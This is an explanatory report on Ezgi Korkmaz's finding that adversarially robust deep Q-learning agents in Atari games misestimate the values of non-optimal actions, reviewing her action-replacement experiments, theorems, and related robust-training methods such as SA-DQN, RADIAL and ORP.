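# Ezgi Korkmaz's finding that adversarially trained policies misestimate the values of non-optimal actions

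## What the agent estimates, and what adversarial training changes

In her 2021 paper *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions*, Ezgi Korkmaz, then at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, reported a side effect of training game-playing AI agents to withstand small, deliberate disturbances of their input. These agents estimated the values of the actions they didn't choose less accurately than ordinary agents did. They could still choose the best action well even when their estimates for the others were poor.

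### Q-values and the ranking of actions

The agents learn by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program finds out by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. At each step the agent is in some state, takes one of a fixed set of actions, collects a reward (possibly zero) and moves to a new state. In the Atari video games that Korkmaz used, the state is what the screen shows, the actions are joystick moves and the rewards are points. Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. A point that arrives t steps from now counts as γ^t points, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a point on the next step is worth 0.9 and a point ten steps away about 0.35.

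The Q-value of an action in a state, also called its state-action value, is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays its best from then on. For perfect play the Q-values satisfy an equation that links each state to the states after it:

Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q\*(s′, a′)

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in state s′, the sum runs over all possible next states, and the maximum picks the best action a′ available in s′. A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that takes in the state and outputs one number per action. Training adjusts the network until the two sides of the equation roughly agree on the transitions the agent has experienced. The agent then takes the action with the highest number, as Huang, Papernot, Goodfellow and colleagues describe in *Adversarial Attacks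 on Neural Network Policies* (2017). During training it also makes some random moves to gain experience of actions it would otherwise never try.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent can take three actions in some state. Action A earns 1 point immediately and leads to a state worth 10, so its Q-value is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Action B earns nothing and leads to the same state, so its Q-value is 9. Action C earns 5 points and ends the game, so its Q-value is 5. The agent should take A because it has the highest Q-value. C has the lowest, even though its immediate reward is the largest.

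A second agent might estimate values of 10, 2 and 7 for the same three actions. It would also take A. If its top-ranked action is right in every other state too, it will play exactly as an agent with correct estimates would, and get the same score. Choosing well only requires ranking the best action first, while correct Q-values require an accurate prediction for every action, including those the agent never takes. The second agent's errors would affect its play only if something kept it from taking A. It would then choose C and collect 5, when B was worth 9.

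Throughout, a non-optimal action means any action other than the one with the highest Q-value in a given state. For a trained agent, these are the agent's own Q-values. In her later paper on the subject, *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Korkmaz treats the Q-value of such an action as correct if it equals the reward the agent would collect by taking that action once and its own top-ranked action in every later state. The equation above assumes perfect play afterwards, so the two definitions agree when the agent plays perfectly. When it doesn't, Korkmaz's definition is more practical because anyone with a copy of the game can check the value.

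The action gap is the difference between the highest and second-highest Q-values in a state. In the example, the true gap is 1, but the second agent estimates it as 3. A state with a very small true gap is a near-tie. Games that require many decisions a second are likely to contain many near-ties, because moving one frame later often makes no difference. An agent can easily misrank the top two actions in a near-tie, but the mistake does little harm because their true values are almost equal.

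Q-values can also all be higher than the reward the agent goes on to receive, which is called overestimation. An agent that estimated A, B and C at 30, 29 and 25 would have the right ranking and the right gaps, but each estimate would be 20 points too high. Ordinary Q-learning is prone to overestimation, and van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), attributed this to the maximum in the equation. If three actions are each worth 5 and the network's estimates are 4, 5 and 6, the maximum is 6, and training passes that inflated figure back to earlier states. They also pointed out that overoptimistic estimates are not necessarily harmful in themselves, since adding 20 to every Q-value doesn't change the agent's choices. The standard agents in Korkmaz's experiments use their remedy, Double Q-learning, so the ordinary training she compared with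 robust training already included a correction for overestimation.

### Perturbed observations and the 2020 defence

Robust training exists because neural networks are easy to fool. Research had shown that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could alter an image classifier's decision. In 2017 two groups, one of them Huang and colleagues, showed that agents that play from screen images have the same weakness. Both used a quick method called the fast gradient sign method. The attacker works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would mislead the network more, then shifts every pixel slightly in that direction.

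This kind of attack alters the frame the agent sees but not the true state of the game. The agent computes its Q-values from the altered frame and takes the action with the highest value. The game then continues from the true state, where that action may be bad. Perturbations can also occur without an attacker. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the example of a car that plans its route from a faulty GPS reading and drives into a wall.

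A three-state toy problem in their paper shows how bad this can get. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best policy is worth 100 when the agent sees the true state. An adversary who can pass off any state as any other reduces that value to zero. A policy that ignores the state and picks between its two actions at random is worth 50 with or without the adversary. This adversary is far stronger than one who can only nudge pixels, but in both cases a policy that depends heavily on what it sees gives an attacker more to exploit.

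Zhang and colleagues found that attacking an agent during training mostly failed to protect it. In the game BankHeist, an agent trained with half its frames under attack scored 1,126 in normal play and about 9 under attack. So they started from a theorem that limits how much reward the strongest adversary can take away. The limit grows with the largest change an allowed perturbation can make to the agent's action probabilities. For an agent that always takes its top-ranked action, this change is 0 if the top action stays the same and 1 if it doesn't. If no allowed perturbation changes the top action in any state, the adversary can't reduce the reward. But if one succeeds in even a single state, the limit exceeds any loss the rewards could produce, and the theorem no longer guarantees any protection.

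The method they built on this, SA-DQN (SA for "state-adversarial"), is the first that Korkmaz tested; she calls it SA-DDQN, after the Double Q-learning underneath. It adds to the ordinary training loss a regulariser, a penalty term, that pushes the network to keep the same top-ranked action for every frame within a small ball around each state. The ball contains all the frames that differ from the true one by no more than a fixed amount ε in any pixel. Korkmaz writes the goal as a condition on the Q-function: for every state s and every frame ŝ in its ball,

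argmax Q(s, a) = argmax Q(ŝ, a)

where argmax stands for the action with the highest Q-value. The condition concerns the name of the winning action and nothing else. A network could satisfy it with Q-values of 10, 9 and 5, or with 10, 2 and 7. It also makes no distinction between a changed choice that loses the game and a changed choice in a near-tie that costs nothing.

In this report, adversarial training means any method that adds such a requirement to Q-learning. A robust agent is trained this way, while a standard agent is trained with ordinary deep Q-learning and no defence.

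Zhang and colleagues tested SA-DQN on four Atari games with ε set to 1/255, or one brightness level on a 256-level screen. Their attacker knew the network and took ten small steps towards the most damaging frame within the ball. The scores below are averages over 50 episodes, and the robust agent is the stronger of their two variants.

| Game | Standard agent, normal play | Standard agent, under attack | Robust agent, normal play | Robust agent, under attack | Share of actions certified |
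|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 1.000 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1.000 |
| BankHeist | 1,308.4 | 56.4 | 1,235.4 | 1,232.4 | 0.984 |

This was a large improvement for 2020. In Pong, the attack took the standard agent from a perfect score to the worst possible one, while the robust agent lost no points. In normal play, the robust agent scored about 12 per cent lower than the standard agent in Freeway, about 6 per cent lower in BankHeist and the same in Pong. In RoadRunner, the robust agent scored 44,638 in normal play and 44,732 under attack. Increasing the attack to 50 steps made no real difference in any of the four games.

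The last column shows the share of actions that are certified, meaning that no perturbation of the given size can change the agent's choice, even one from an unknown attack. The stronger variant uses convex relaxation to calculate bounds on the network's outputs anywhere in the ball, and an action is certified if those bounds leave no room for another action to overtake it. For this variant, all actions were certified in Freeway and nearly all in BankHeist. The share was only 0.475 in RoadRunner, although the attacks did no measurable damage there. An uncertified action may still withstand attack, because a missing certificate means only that the calculation could not rule out a change of action. The weaker variant had no certified actions in BankHeist and still averaged 1,006 under attack.

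The certificate guarantees that the top-ranked action stays the same under perturbations up to the stated size, in the states the agent visited. In Pong, with every action certified, the final score is guaranteed too. Zhang and colleagues warn that total reward can't be guaranteed for most tasks because the environment's dynamics are too complicated. They did not claim that the Q-values were accurate, and the certificate is not evidence that they are. An agent could wrongly value action B at 2 and still have every action it took certified.

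### Three versions of the finding

Korkmaz's first paper on this studied only one robust method, SA-DQN. The five-page paper appeared in the workshop proceedings of CVPR 2021, a computer-vision conference. Korkmaz's publication list includes it as an oral presentation there and also places it at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in the same year. The paper reported that standard agents had better value estimates for non-optimal actions than SA-DQN agents did. Korkmaz hypothesized that the robust training puts more weight on keeping the top action unchanged than on getting the values right. The paper mentioned overestimation only as a possible risk of such a method.

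A September 2021 manuscript added overestimation to the finding. The fullest version is the ICLR 2026 paper, *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*. It includes theorems built on small artificial problems with linear Q-functions, and it adds two training methods, RADIAL (Oikarinen et al., 2021) and Optimal Robust Policy, or ORP (Li et al., 2024). The main paper covers SA-DQN and ORP, and the supplementary material contains the RADIAL results.

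The terms changed between the papers along with the scope. Adversarial training became "ε-invariance training", after the ball of radius ε. The estimates for non-optimal actions became "counterfactual" values, since they concern what would have happened had the agent acted otherwise. In the 2026 paper, "misaligned" describes values that do not match the actions' real worth, or the way human brains appear to rank the options they turn down; it does not mean that the agent pursues the wrong goal.

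The conclusion also became much stronger. In 2021 Korkmaz thought the result could help in building robust and reliable agents. By 2026 Korkmaz described a fundamental trade-off between robustness and counterfactual knowledge, and called for an urgent reconsideration of this line of safety research. The main experiment is still the one from the workshop paper. It forces a trained agent to take its second-ranked action in some share of the states it visits, and measures how much of its score the agent loses.

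## The action-replacement test and its results

### How the test works

In the 2026 paper, Korkmaz first describes a simple version of the test. The agent takes its i-th ranked action in one randomly chosen state, then its top-ranked action for the rest of the game. The loss is the drop in score compared with an undisturbed game. If the Q-values rank the actions correctly, the loss should never shrink as i increases, and the worst action should cause the largest loss.

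The experiment she ran replaces many actions in a game instead of one:

1. In every state, rank the actions by the agent's own Q-values.
2. Choose a rank to test and a fraction Ω, and pick that share of the states at random.
3. In those states, make the agent take the action at the chosen rank. Everywhere else, let it take its top-ranked action.
4. Compare the final score with the agent's normal score.

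The comparison gives the performance drop:

P = (normal score − score with replaced actions) / (normal score − lowest possible score)

Suppose an agent normally scores 1,300 in a game with a minimum score of 0, and scores 910 when the test replaces some of its actions. Its performance drop is 390/1,300, or 0.3.

Repeating this for different values of Ω gives a curve for each rank. The area under the curve is the average drop over all fractions from 0 to 1. If the drop rose linearly from zero at Ω = 0 to a total loss at Ω = 1, the area would be 0.5. Korkmaz writes that one curve "τ-dominates" another if its area is larger by more than τ, but she doesn't set a minimum τ for a difference to count.

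The earlier example with three actions shows what the test can detect. The true values of actions A, B and C were 10, 9 and 5. An agent with correct estimates loses 1 point when it has to take its second-best action, B, and 5 points when it has to take its worst, C. The other agent estimated the values at 10, 2 and 7, so it ranks C second and B last. It loses 5 points when it has to take the action it ranks second and 1 point when it has to take the one it ranks last.

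### Games, agents and episodes

When Korkmaz compared Double DQN and SA-DDQN agents in 2021, she replaced their actions only with the second-best action and averaged the results over 10 episodes (complete games). The 2026 paper also tests replacement with the worst action, the one with the lowest Q-value.

Its main results come from three Atari games. In BankHeist the player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks, in RoadRunner the player runs from a coyote, and in Freeway the player steers a chicken across lanes of traffic. According to the games' pages from the Farama Foundation, which maintains the software researchers use to run Atari games, BankHeist and RoadRunner have 18 actions each, while Freeway has only three by default: doing nothing, moving up and moving down.

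Korkmaz does not report in either paper how many agents she trained with each method. Two runs of the same training method can produce agents that play quite differently. If she trained only one agent with each method, her standard errors reflect only variation between games, so they would show that these particular agents differ, but not how reliably the training methods do.

### The results for second-best and worst actions

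The 2026 paper gives these areas under the performance-drop curves, with standard errors:

| Game | Replacement action | Robust agent | Standard agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | Second-best | 0.449 ± 0.007 | 0.191 ± 0.04 |
| BankHeist | Worst | 0.311 ± 0.011 | 0.398 ± 0.011 |
| RoadRunner | Second-best | 0.414 ± 0.015 | 0.247 ± 0.009 |
| RoadRunner | Worst | 0.345 ± 0.011 | 0.393 ± 0.002 |
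| Freeway | Second-best | 0.351 ± 0.009 | 0.302 ± 0.007 |
| Freeway | Worst | 0.241 ± 0.007 | 0.311 ± 0.010 |

Korkmaz doesn't name the robust method behind these numbers. It is probably SA-DDQN, since the results for ORP and RADIAL appear separately.

In all three games, the robust agent loses more than the standard agent when it takes its second-best action and less when it takes its worst. The difference for the second-best action is large in BankHeist (0.258) and RoadRunner (0.167) but only 0.049 in Freeway. Even the Freeway difference is about four times its standard error, so random variation between episodes is unlikely to explain any of the three.

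The larger drop from the second-best action doesn't show that the robust agent's estimates are worse, as Korkmaz takes it to. Suppose a robust agent values its top action at 10 and its second-best at 4, and the second-best action really is worth 4 to it. Replacing the top action with the second-best will lower its performance a lot, as its Q-values predict. The test measures the size of the drop but doesn't compare it with the drop the Q-values predict.

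Two agents playing the same game can face different true gaps because the value of an action depends on how the agent plays afterwards. An agent that recovers badly from a mistake loses more by making one. The two agents also reach different states. Korkmaz's own figures show that the robust agents estimate a wider action gap than the standard agents do, so they rate their second-best action as much worse than their best, and it is. On this evidence alone, their estimates could be very accurate.

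The worst-action results make that explanation much harder to accept. If the robust agents simply recovered badly from mistakes, they should also lose more than the standard agents from the worst action, but they lose less in every game.

### The reversal inside the robust agent

Comparing the robust agent with itself gives better evidence than comparing it with a standard agent, because the game, the normal score and the ability to recover are then the same on both sides. The area is 0.449 for its second-best action and 0.311 for its worst action in BankHeist, 0.414 and 0.345 in RoadRunner, and 0.351 and 0.241 in Freeway. In all three games, the action the agent ranks last does less damage than the one it ranks second, by about 4 to 11 times the standard error of the difference.

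Correct Q-values would rule this out for single replacements. Taking the i-th ranked action a_i once, instead of the top action a_1, costs

Q(s, a_1) − Q(s, a_i)

and in every state this is at least as large for the worst action as for the second-best, because the worst action has the lowest Q-value by definition. An average over states must come out the same way. If it comes out the other way, some of the Q-values are wrong, and wrong enough to change the order of the actions.

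The standard agent passes this check easily in BankHeist (0.191 for the second-best action, 0.398 for the worst) and RoadRunner (0.247 and 0.393). In Freeway it scores 0.302 and 0.311, a difference of about one standard error. Freeway has three actions, so the second-best and the worst are the only non-optimal ones, and the test provides no real evidence that the standard agent can tell them apart. They may be about equally bad in the states that agent visits. Either way, the Freeway result lends little support to Korkmaz's broader claim that standard reinforcement learning inherently learns the values of actions not taken, though it does show that the robust agent gets the order wrong.

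Korkmaz concludes from the reversal that robust training methods "assign random values to the counterfactual actions". But if the agent ranked its non-optimal actions at random, the second-ranked action would be no better or worse on average than the last-ranked one, and the two curves would roughly coincide. Instead, the last-ranked action is better in all three games. This points to a systematic error, and an agent with a systematic error still has some information about its options, though in the wrong order. The values in between might be random, because the test covers only the top, second and last ranks, which leaves 15 actions untested in the two games with 18 actions.

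### Many replacements in one game

A Q-value predicts the result of departing from the top-ranked action once, so it doesn't predict what happens to an agent that has to take its second-best action half the time. Korkmaz's experiment makes the agent depart repeatedly, in a fraction of the game's states that ranges up to all of them, and the area under the curve weights high fractions as much as low ones.

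In principle, this could produce a reversal even with correct Q-values. In BankHeist, the player can drop sticks of dynamite to destroy police cars, but loses a life by running over one dropped earlier. Dropping one unnecessary stick may be almost harmless, so an agent could correctly rank "turn left and drop dynamite" just below "turn left". Making it take the dynamite action in half of all states would litter the maze with dynamite. An action that only wastes a moment could then do less damage over a whole game, even if the agent had correctly ranked it last for a single use.

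This can't easily explain the large reversal in Freeway, which has no dynamite. Korkmaz also plots the two curves for a robust agent and finds that, of the two replacements, the worst action reduces performance less at every fraction of states, even the small fractions where replacements are furthest apart. That makes it less likely that the reversal comes purely from replacements building up, although even 1 per cent of the states in a long game can mean dozens of replacements.

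Repetition can also magnify small errors, as in Freeway. If the way ahead is clear, standing still for one step delays the chicken slightly, and stepping back delays it somewhat more. An agent that ranks stepping back above standing still is wrong, but the error matters very little in any one state. Repeating it hundreds of times visibly lowers the score. So the areas can be clearly reversed even if the error in each state is tiny.

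The performance drop also differs from a Q-value because it uses the final score, which counts all points equally, while Q-values discount later rewards. With a typical discount factor of 0.99, a point 500 steps away counts for less than a hundredth of a point now. A player who loses a life early in RoadRunner may lose thousands of points near the end of the game, yet this would barely affect a correct Q-value. An agent could therefore be correct, in terms of discounted reward, to rank a life-losing action above one that forfeits a few points immediately, but the ranking would look wrong on this test.

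The simple version of the test would avoid most of these problems. An Atari emulator can save and restore a game, so a researcher could return to the same state for each action, take that action once, let the agent play on normally, and add up the discounted rewards. The results would be in the same units as the Q-values and would show the size of each error as well as any mistakes in how the actions are ranked. Korkmaz describes this experiment but reports results only for the version with many replacements.

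### Actions that do the same thing

BankHeist and RoadRunner each have 18 actions: nine joystick positions (eight directions and centred), each with or without the fire button pressed. Many of these actions probably have the same effect in a given state. For example, in a BankHeist corridor that runs only left and right, "right" and "up-right" may both move the car right. An agent that ranks these two first and second will lose almost nothing when the test replaces one with the other.

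This might account for part of the standard agent's small drop in BankHeist. Assigning similar values to equivalent actions is correct, so the result would still count in the standard agent's favour, but it would be much less impressive than accurately estimating what would happen if it drove the other way. Redundant actions could also help explain the robust agent's reversal. If it gave the lowest Q-value to a near-copy of its best action, taking its "worst" action would do little harm, while taking its second-best might be a real mistake. That would be the kind of misestimate Korkmaz describes, but less alarming than a failure to distinguish good moves from disastrous ones.

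Korkmaz doesn't report which actions ranked second and last, how often they did the same thing as the top action, or how many actions were in the set. On its *Environment Specifications* page, the Farama Foundation encourages researchers to report whether they restricted the agent to the minimal set for a game, because this can have a large effect on performance. The choice would matter a great deal in Freeway. The minimal set there has three actions, so the second-best and worst are the only alternatives to the top one. With all 18 actions enabled, there would be other alternatives, and most actions would be copies of one another.

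### ORP and RADIAL

For the two newer methods, Korkmaz shows curves but gives no areas. The ORP curves cover both the second-best and the worst action. As before, she reports that the ORP agent loses more than a standard agent when it takes its second-best action and less when it takes its worst. The caption doesn't name the game.

Korkmaz tests the RADIAL agent's second-best action in BankHeist and RoadRunner, but its worst action only in RoadRunner, so the agent's results for the two actions can be compared only in that game. In RoadRunner, the RADIAL agent's curve is well above the standard agent's for the second-best action and below it for the worst action.

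The three methods use different training losses, so these results make it less likely that the finding is specific to SA-DDQN. But they only weakly support the supplement's claim that robust training causes this effect "independent from the training techniques used". All three methods are additions or changes to deep Q-learning, and for two of them Korkmaz either tested fewer games or gave no figures that a reader could compare.

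### Higher Q-values and wider gaps

Korkmaz also plots the Q-value of the top-ranked action over the states of a game. The robust agents' values are higher than the standard agent's, and the supplement shows the same for RADIAL. She writes that the agents perform similarly, so the higher values must be overestimates.

Korkmaz infers the overestimation from comparing two agents. She didn't measure it directly by adding up the discounted rewards that each agent went on to receive, so the standard agent's values could be too low instead of the robust agent's being too high, or both could be wrong by different amounts. Equal final scores don't rule out these possibilities, because an agent that collects the same points sooner has higher true Q-values along the way.

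It's also uncertain how similar the scores were, since Korkmaz doesn't report them. Other researchers' agents give some idea. A follow-up paper on the method that Korkmaz calls ORP, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), lists these average scores in normal play. The method appears there as CAR-DQN, and "stronger" marks the variants trained with convex relaxation:

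| Agent | Freeway | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 33.9 | 41,492 |
| SA-DQN, weaker variant | 33.6 | 33,380 |
| SA-DQN, stronger variant | 30.0 | 46,372 |
| RADIAL | 33.1 | 46,224 |
| ORP, stronger variant | 33.2 | 49,398 |

In RoadRunner, the ORP agent scored 19 per cent more than the standard agent. The original ORP paper, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), reports a similar score of 49,700 for another variant. An agent that earns more should have higher Q-values, so the higher score could explain some of the difference in Q-values there. In Freeway, the stronger SA-DQN agent earned less than the standard agent, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' own tests. If its Q-values were still higher, overestimation would be a natural explanation. Korkmaz doesn't specify which SA-DQN variant she used, which also matters because the weaker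 one scored 20 per cent below the standard agent in RoadRunner.

The last measurements concern the action gap, which is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. Korkmaz plots the values of the best, second-best and worst actions and finds a wider action gap in the robust agents. She normalised the values because the robust agents' Q-values were higher, so the graph doesn't show how many points each agent expected to lose by taking its second-best action. The result bears on an older hypothesis that widening the action gap reduces overestimation. If Korkmaz is right that the robust agents overestimate, they are a counterexample, because they have both wider gaps and inflated values.

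### Replication

The 2026 paper probably reuses the 2021 paper's BankHeist experiment for the second-best action. Both papers report, in nearly identical words, that the standard agent's drop stays at or below 0.55 even when the test replaces its action in a large share of states. The two results therefore shouldn't count as separate confirmations. The new evidence in 2026 comes from the worst-action results and the additional training methods.

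No other group seems to have published a replication, though one would take fairly few resources. Zhang and colleagues' code release, *SA-DQN*, includes trained robust agents for four Atari games, including all three in Korkmaz's table. Because of limited computing resources, they trained both these agents and the standard agents used for comparison for 6 million frames, while most DQN papers use 20 million. Korkmaz doesn't report how long her agents trained. A replication would need to vary training length, because an agent learns about the actions it rarely takes mostly from its occasional random moves, and a shorter run contains fewer of them.

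## Why robust training could distort the values

In 2021 Korkmaz suggested that robust training preserves the top action's rank but makes the values less accurate. Her 2026 paper supports this with two theorems about small artificial problems. One shows that accurate values and robustness can conflict, and the other shows that distorted values can have a lower training loss than the true values.

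### What the regulariser rewards

Korkmaz writes the regulariser that SA-DQN adds to the training loss as

R(θ) = Σ_s max_ŝ max_(a ≠ a\*) [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*)]

Here θ is the network's parameters, a\* is the top-ranked action in the true state s, and ŝ is any frame in the ball around s. For each state, the formula subtracts the Q-value of a\* from that of the highest-ranked rival action in each frame, and takes the largest result. That result is negative if a\* stays ahead in every frame. Training minimises the sum of R and the ordinary loss, so a bigger lead for a\* always helps.

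The regulariser R does not depend on the rewards, so only the ordinary loss moves the estimates towards the true values. In the earlier example, the true values of three actions were 10, 9 and 5, and a second agent estimated them at 10, 2 and 7. Ignoring perturbations, R is 9 − 10 = −1 for the correct values and 7 − 10 = −3 for the wrong ones, and lower is better.

### A near-tie that accurate values can't protect

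Theorem 3.3 concerns a problem with two actions and two states a distance of 1 apart. It assumes linear Q-values, which change at a constant rate along the line from one state to the other. Korkmaz leaves ε general. With ε = 0.05, the two actions are nearly tied in state one, where their true values are 0.005 and 0. In state two, their true values are 0.8 and 1.0.

At a distance x from state one, any linear function that matches these values gives action 1 a value of 0.005 + 0.795x and action 2 a value of x. The two are equal at x ≈ 0.024, which is inside the ball of radius 0.05. A small perturbation can therefore change the top action, so no accurate linear function is robust here.

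Korkmaz then gives a robust linear function with values of 0.8 and 0.7 in state one. It still ranks action 1 first but overestimates that action's value by a factor of 160. A far smaller change on the same line would also have worked, since lowering action 2's value in state one from 0 to −0.006 moves the crossing point just outside the ball.

| Estimates in state one | Distance at which the top action changes | Robust at ε = 0.05? | Largest error |
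|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 and 0 (true values) | 0.024 | No | 0 |
| 0.8 and 0.7 (Korkmaz's alternative) | 0.333 | Yes | 0.795 |
| 0.005 and −0.006 | 0.052 | Yes | 0.006 |

The theorem proves that a robust function can overestimate values enormously, but not that it must. The smaller change keeps the top action's value exactly right and preserves the order of the actions, but it makes the value of a non-optimal action slightly wrong, which is the mildest form of the error hypothesized in 2021.

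The proof also works only if the Q-values are linear. A neural network could be both accurate and robust by holding them at 0.005 and 0 throughout the ball and letting them change only further out, but in practice this takes great precision. With a gap of 0.005, the top action changes as soon as the higher estimate is 0.0025 too low and the lower one 0.0025 too high, anywhere in the ball. Widening the gap is an easier way to satisfy the condition, even though the change of action it prevents would reduce the value by only 0.005.

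### A case where distortion lowers the loss

Theorem 3.7 is closer to what happens in training because it compares the losses of accurate and distorted values. The problem again has two states, but with three actions, and every action leads to the other state. Action 1 is best in state one and worst in state two, action 2 is the reverse, and action 3 is second-best in both. In her proof, Korkmaz multiplies the network's weights for actions 1 and 2 by 1 + λ and those for action 3 by 1 − λ.

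Suppose the best action is worth 1, the second-best 0.10 and the worst 0.09, with γ = 0.99, λ = 0.1 and a ball of radius 0.1. The results are then:

| | True values | Distorted values |
|---|---|---|
| Best action | 1 | 1.1 |
| Second-best action | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Worst action | 0.09 | 0.099 |
| Regulariser | −1.517 | −1.691 |
| Ordinary loss | 0 | 0.007 |
| Total loss | −1.517 | −1.684 |

The distorted values overestimate the best action and reverse the order of the other two, but their total loss is 0.167 lower. The proof measures the ball by straight-line distance, while the paper defines it by the largest change to any one coordinate. This makes little difference, because under the paper's definition, with the problem's three basic directions as coordinate axes, the regulariser falls by 0.16 instead of 0.17.

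Overestimation adds little to the ordinary loss here because each state's training target includes 0.99 times the top value in the other state. If both top values rise by 0.1, the targets rise by 0.099, so the error for the best action is only 0.001. Nearly all of the ordinary loss comes from the two non-optimal actions.

The swap happens because the states share weights. Action 2 is best in state two, so the regulariser favours a higher value for it there. The same weights determine action 2's value in state one, so that value rises too, even though action 2 is the worst action there. Action 3 isn't the best action in any state, so only the ordinary loss keeps its value from falling.

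This could explain the reversal that Korkmaz measured in robust agents, whose second-ranked action did more damage than their last-ranked one. If the mechanism operates in Atari games, a robust agent's second-ranked action should often be the best one in other states, and its last-ranked action should rarely be the best in any state. A researcher could check this by recording how the agent ranks each joystick move across states.

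Without shared weights, the regulariser would lower the second-best action's value until it matched the third-best's, then lower both together, because it acts only on the highest-valued non-optimal action. The non-optimal actions would end up with nearly equal values, and small errors would decide their order. That would look more like the random values Korkmaz describes than the consistent reversal she found.

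### The floor and the weight in SA-DQN

The regulariser that Zhang and colleagues published has a feature that Korkmaz's version leaves out. For each state it takes

max{ max_ŝ max_(a ≠ a\*) [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*)], −c }

so it can't fall below −c. Once the top action leads every rival by at least c throughout the ball, a bigger lead earns nothing. In the example for Theorem 3.7, the true values already give a lead of about 0.76 in each state. If c were smaller than that, the regulariser would be the same for the true and the distorted values, and the distortion would only add to the ordinary loss.

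Zhang and colleagues' paper describes c only as "a small positive constant", but their training code sets it to 1 by default. The example therefore still gives an incentive to distort the values, because both 0.76 and the distorted lead of 0.85 are below 1.

A floor of 1 is also high for Atari. Training clips each reward to between −1 and 1 and uses a discount factor of 0.99, so no state's value can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. An action that wastes one step, earning nothing and leaving the game as it was, has a Q-value 1 per cent lower than the state's value. That difference is at most 1, and it is only 0.1 in a state with a value of 10. If the second-best action only wastes a step, the gap between the correct Q-values of the top two actions will almost never reach the floor, and the regulariser will keep pushing the two values apart.

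How far the values move depends on the regulariser's weight in training. Korkmaz's theorem uses a weight of 1, while Zhang and colleagues chose from 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. At 0.02, the distortion in the table raises the total loss, because it lowers the weighted regulariser by about 0.003 but adds 0.007 to the ordinary loss. A smaller distortion still lowers the total loss. Among the distortions Korkmaz considers, the total loss is lowest at λ ≈ 0.03, where the best action's value is 1.03 and the other two actions keep their order. Those two would swap only if their true values were within a few per cent of each other.

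The example counts errors in all three actions equally, but real training doesn't. The ordinary loss covers only the actions the agent actually took, while the regulariser applies in every state that training samples. Suppose the agent takes a certain non-optimal action on 1 in 100 visits to a state, and that training can adjust each Q-value separately. Lowering that action's value by x (up to 1) adds an average of 0.01 × x²/2 per visit to the ordinary loss and reduces the regulariser's contribution by its weight times x. With a weight of 0.005, the total loss is lowest when the estimate is 0.5 too low. With a weight of 0.02, the estimate keeps falling until the lead reaches the floor. SA-DQN replays surprising transitions more often, which would reduce the effect, but even a small weight can greatly change the estimated value of an action the agent rarely tries.

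The top action's value stays much closer to its training target because the agent takes that action nearly all the time. With a weight of 0.02, the regulariser keeps it only about 0.02 above the target. But the target includes the next state's top value, which is also too high. If the regulariser stays active in every state, the excess adds up to 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2. So a small increase in each state could produce the overestimation that Korkmaz infers from her plots.

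### The theory behind ORP

Korkmaz calls the trade-off between robustness and accurate values fundamental. Haoran Li and colleagues, who designed the method she calls ORP, had reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* and extended their theory in the 2025 follow-up.

Zhang and colleagues proved that in some problems no policy is best in every state against the strongest adversary. Li and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that an allowed perturbation never changes which action is truly optimal (the "consistency assumption"). An adversary can then show the agent only frames with the same optimal action as the true frame. Under this assumption, accurate values would be enough for robustness, because an agent with perfect Q-values would still take the right action, and the best policy for the ordinary game would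 also be the best under attack.

Li and colleagues argue that standard agents are fragile because ordinary training reduces the average error of the Q-values. They construct a problem in which the average error can be arbitrarily small while almost every state has a frame nearby that misleads the agent. If the largest error is small instead, only states close to a change of best action remain vulnerable. Their method, CAR-DQN, therefore targets the largest errors. For each recorded step of play, it finds the frame in the ball where the Q-value of the action taken is furthest from the ordinary training target, and reduces that error. Steps with larger errors get more weight.

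In BankHeist, agents trained on average error scored 1,325.5 in normal play and 27 under attack, while CAR-DQN agents scored 1,356 and 1,356.5. In RoadRunner, the attack reduced the average-error agents' score from 43,795 to 0 and the CAR-DQN agents' score only from 49,500 to 48,230.

The CAR-DQN loss has no term that favours a wide gap between Q-values. It pulls the values at perturbed frames towards the same targets as ordinary Q-learning, so Korkmaz's Theorem 3.7 doesn't apply to it. RADIAL's penalty, as Korkmaz describes it, multiplies the overlap between two actions' possible values by the difference between their Q-values, so two actions with nearly equal Q-values add almost nothing to it. If agents trained with SA-DQN, RADIAL and CAR-DQN all misjudge their non-optimal actions in the same way, as her curves suggest, the SA-DQN regulariser can't be the whole cause.

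The theory behind CAR-DQN doesn't guarantee accurate values for non-optimal actions either. Its objective weights each error by how often the agent visits the state and takes the action. By the end of training, the stronger CAR-DQN variant makes random moves 1 per cent of the time. If it spreads them evenly over 18 actions, an error in a non-optimal action counts for less than a thousandth as much as the same error in the top action. Standard training also gives these actions little weight, so this alone can't explain why an ORP agent would estimate them worse.

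Li and colleagues' training procedure allows a direct test. Each of their agents starts as a copy of a standard agent trained for 6 million steps, then trains robustly for another 4.5 million. A researcher could measure the errors for non-optimal actions before and after the robust training, and compare them with the errors of a second copy given 4.5 million more steps of ordinary training.

### How common near-ties are

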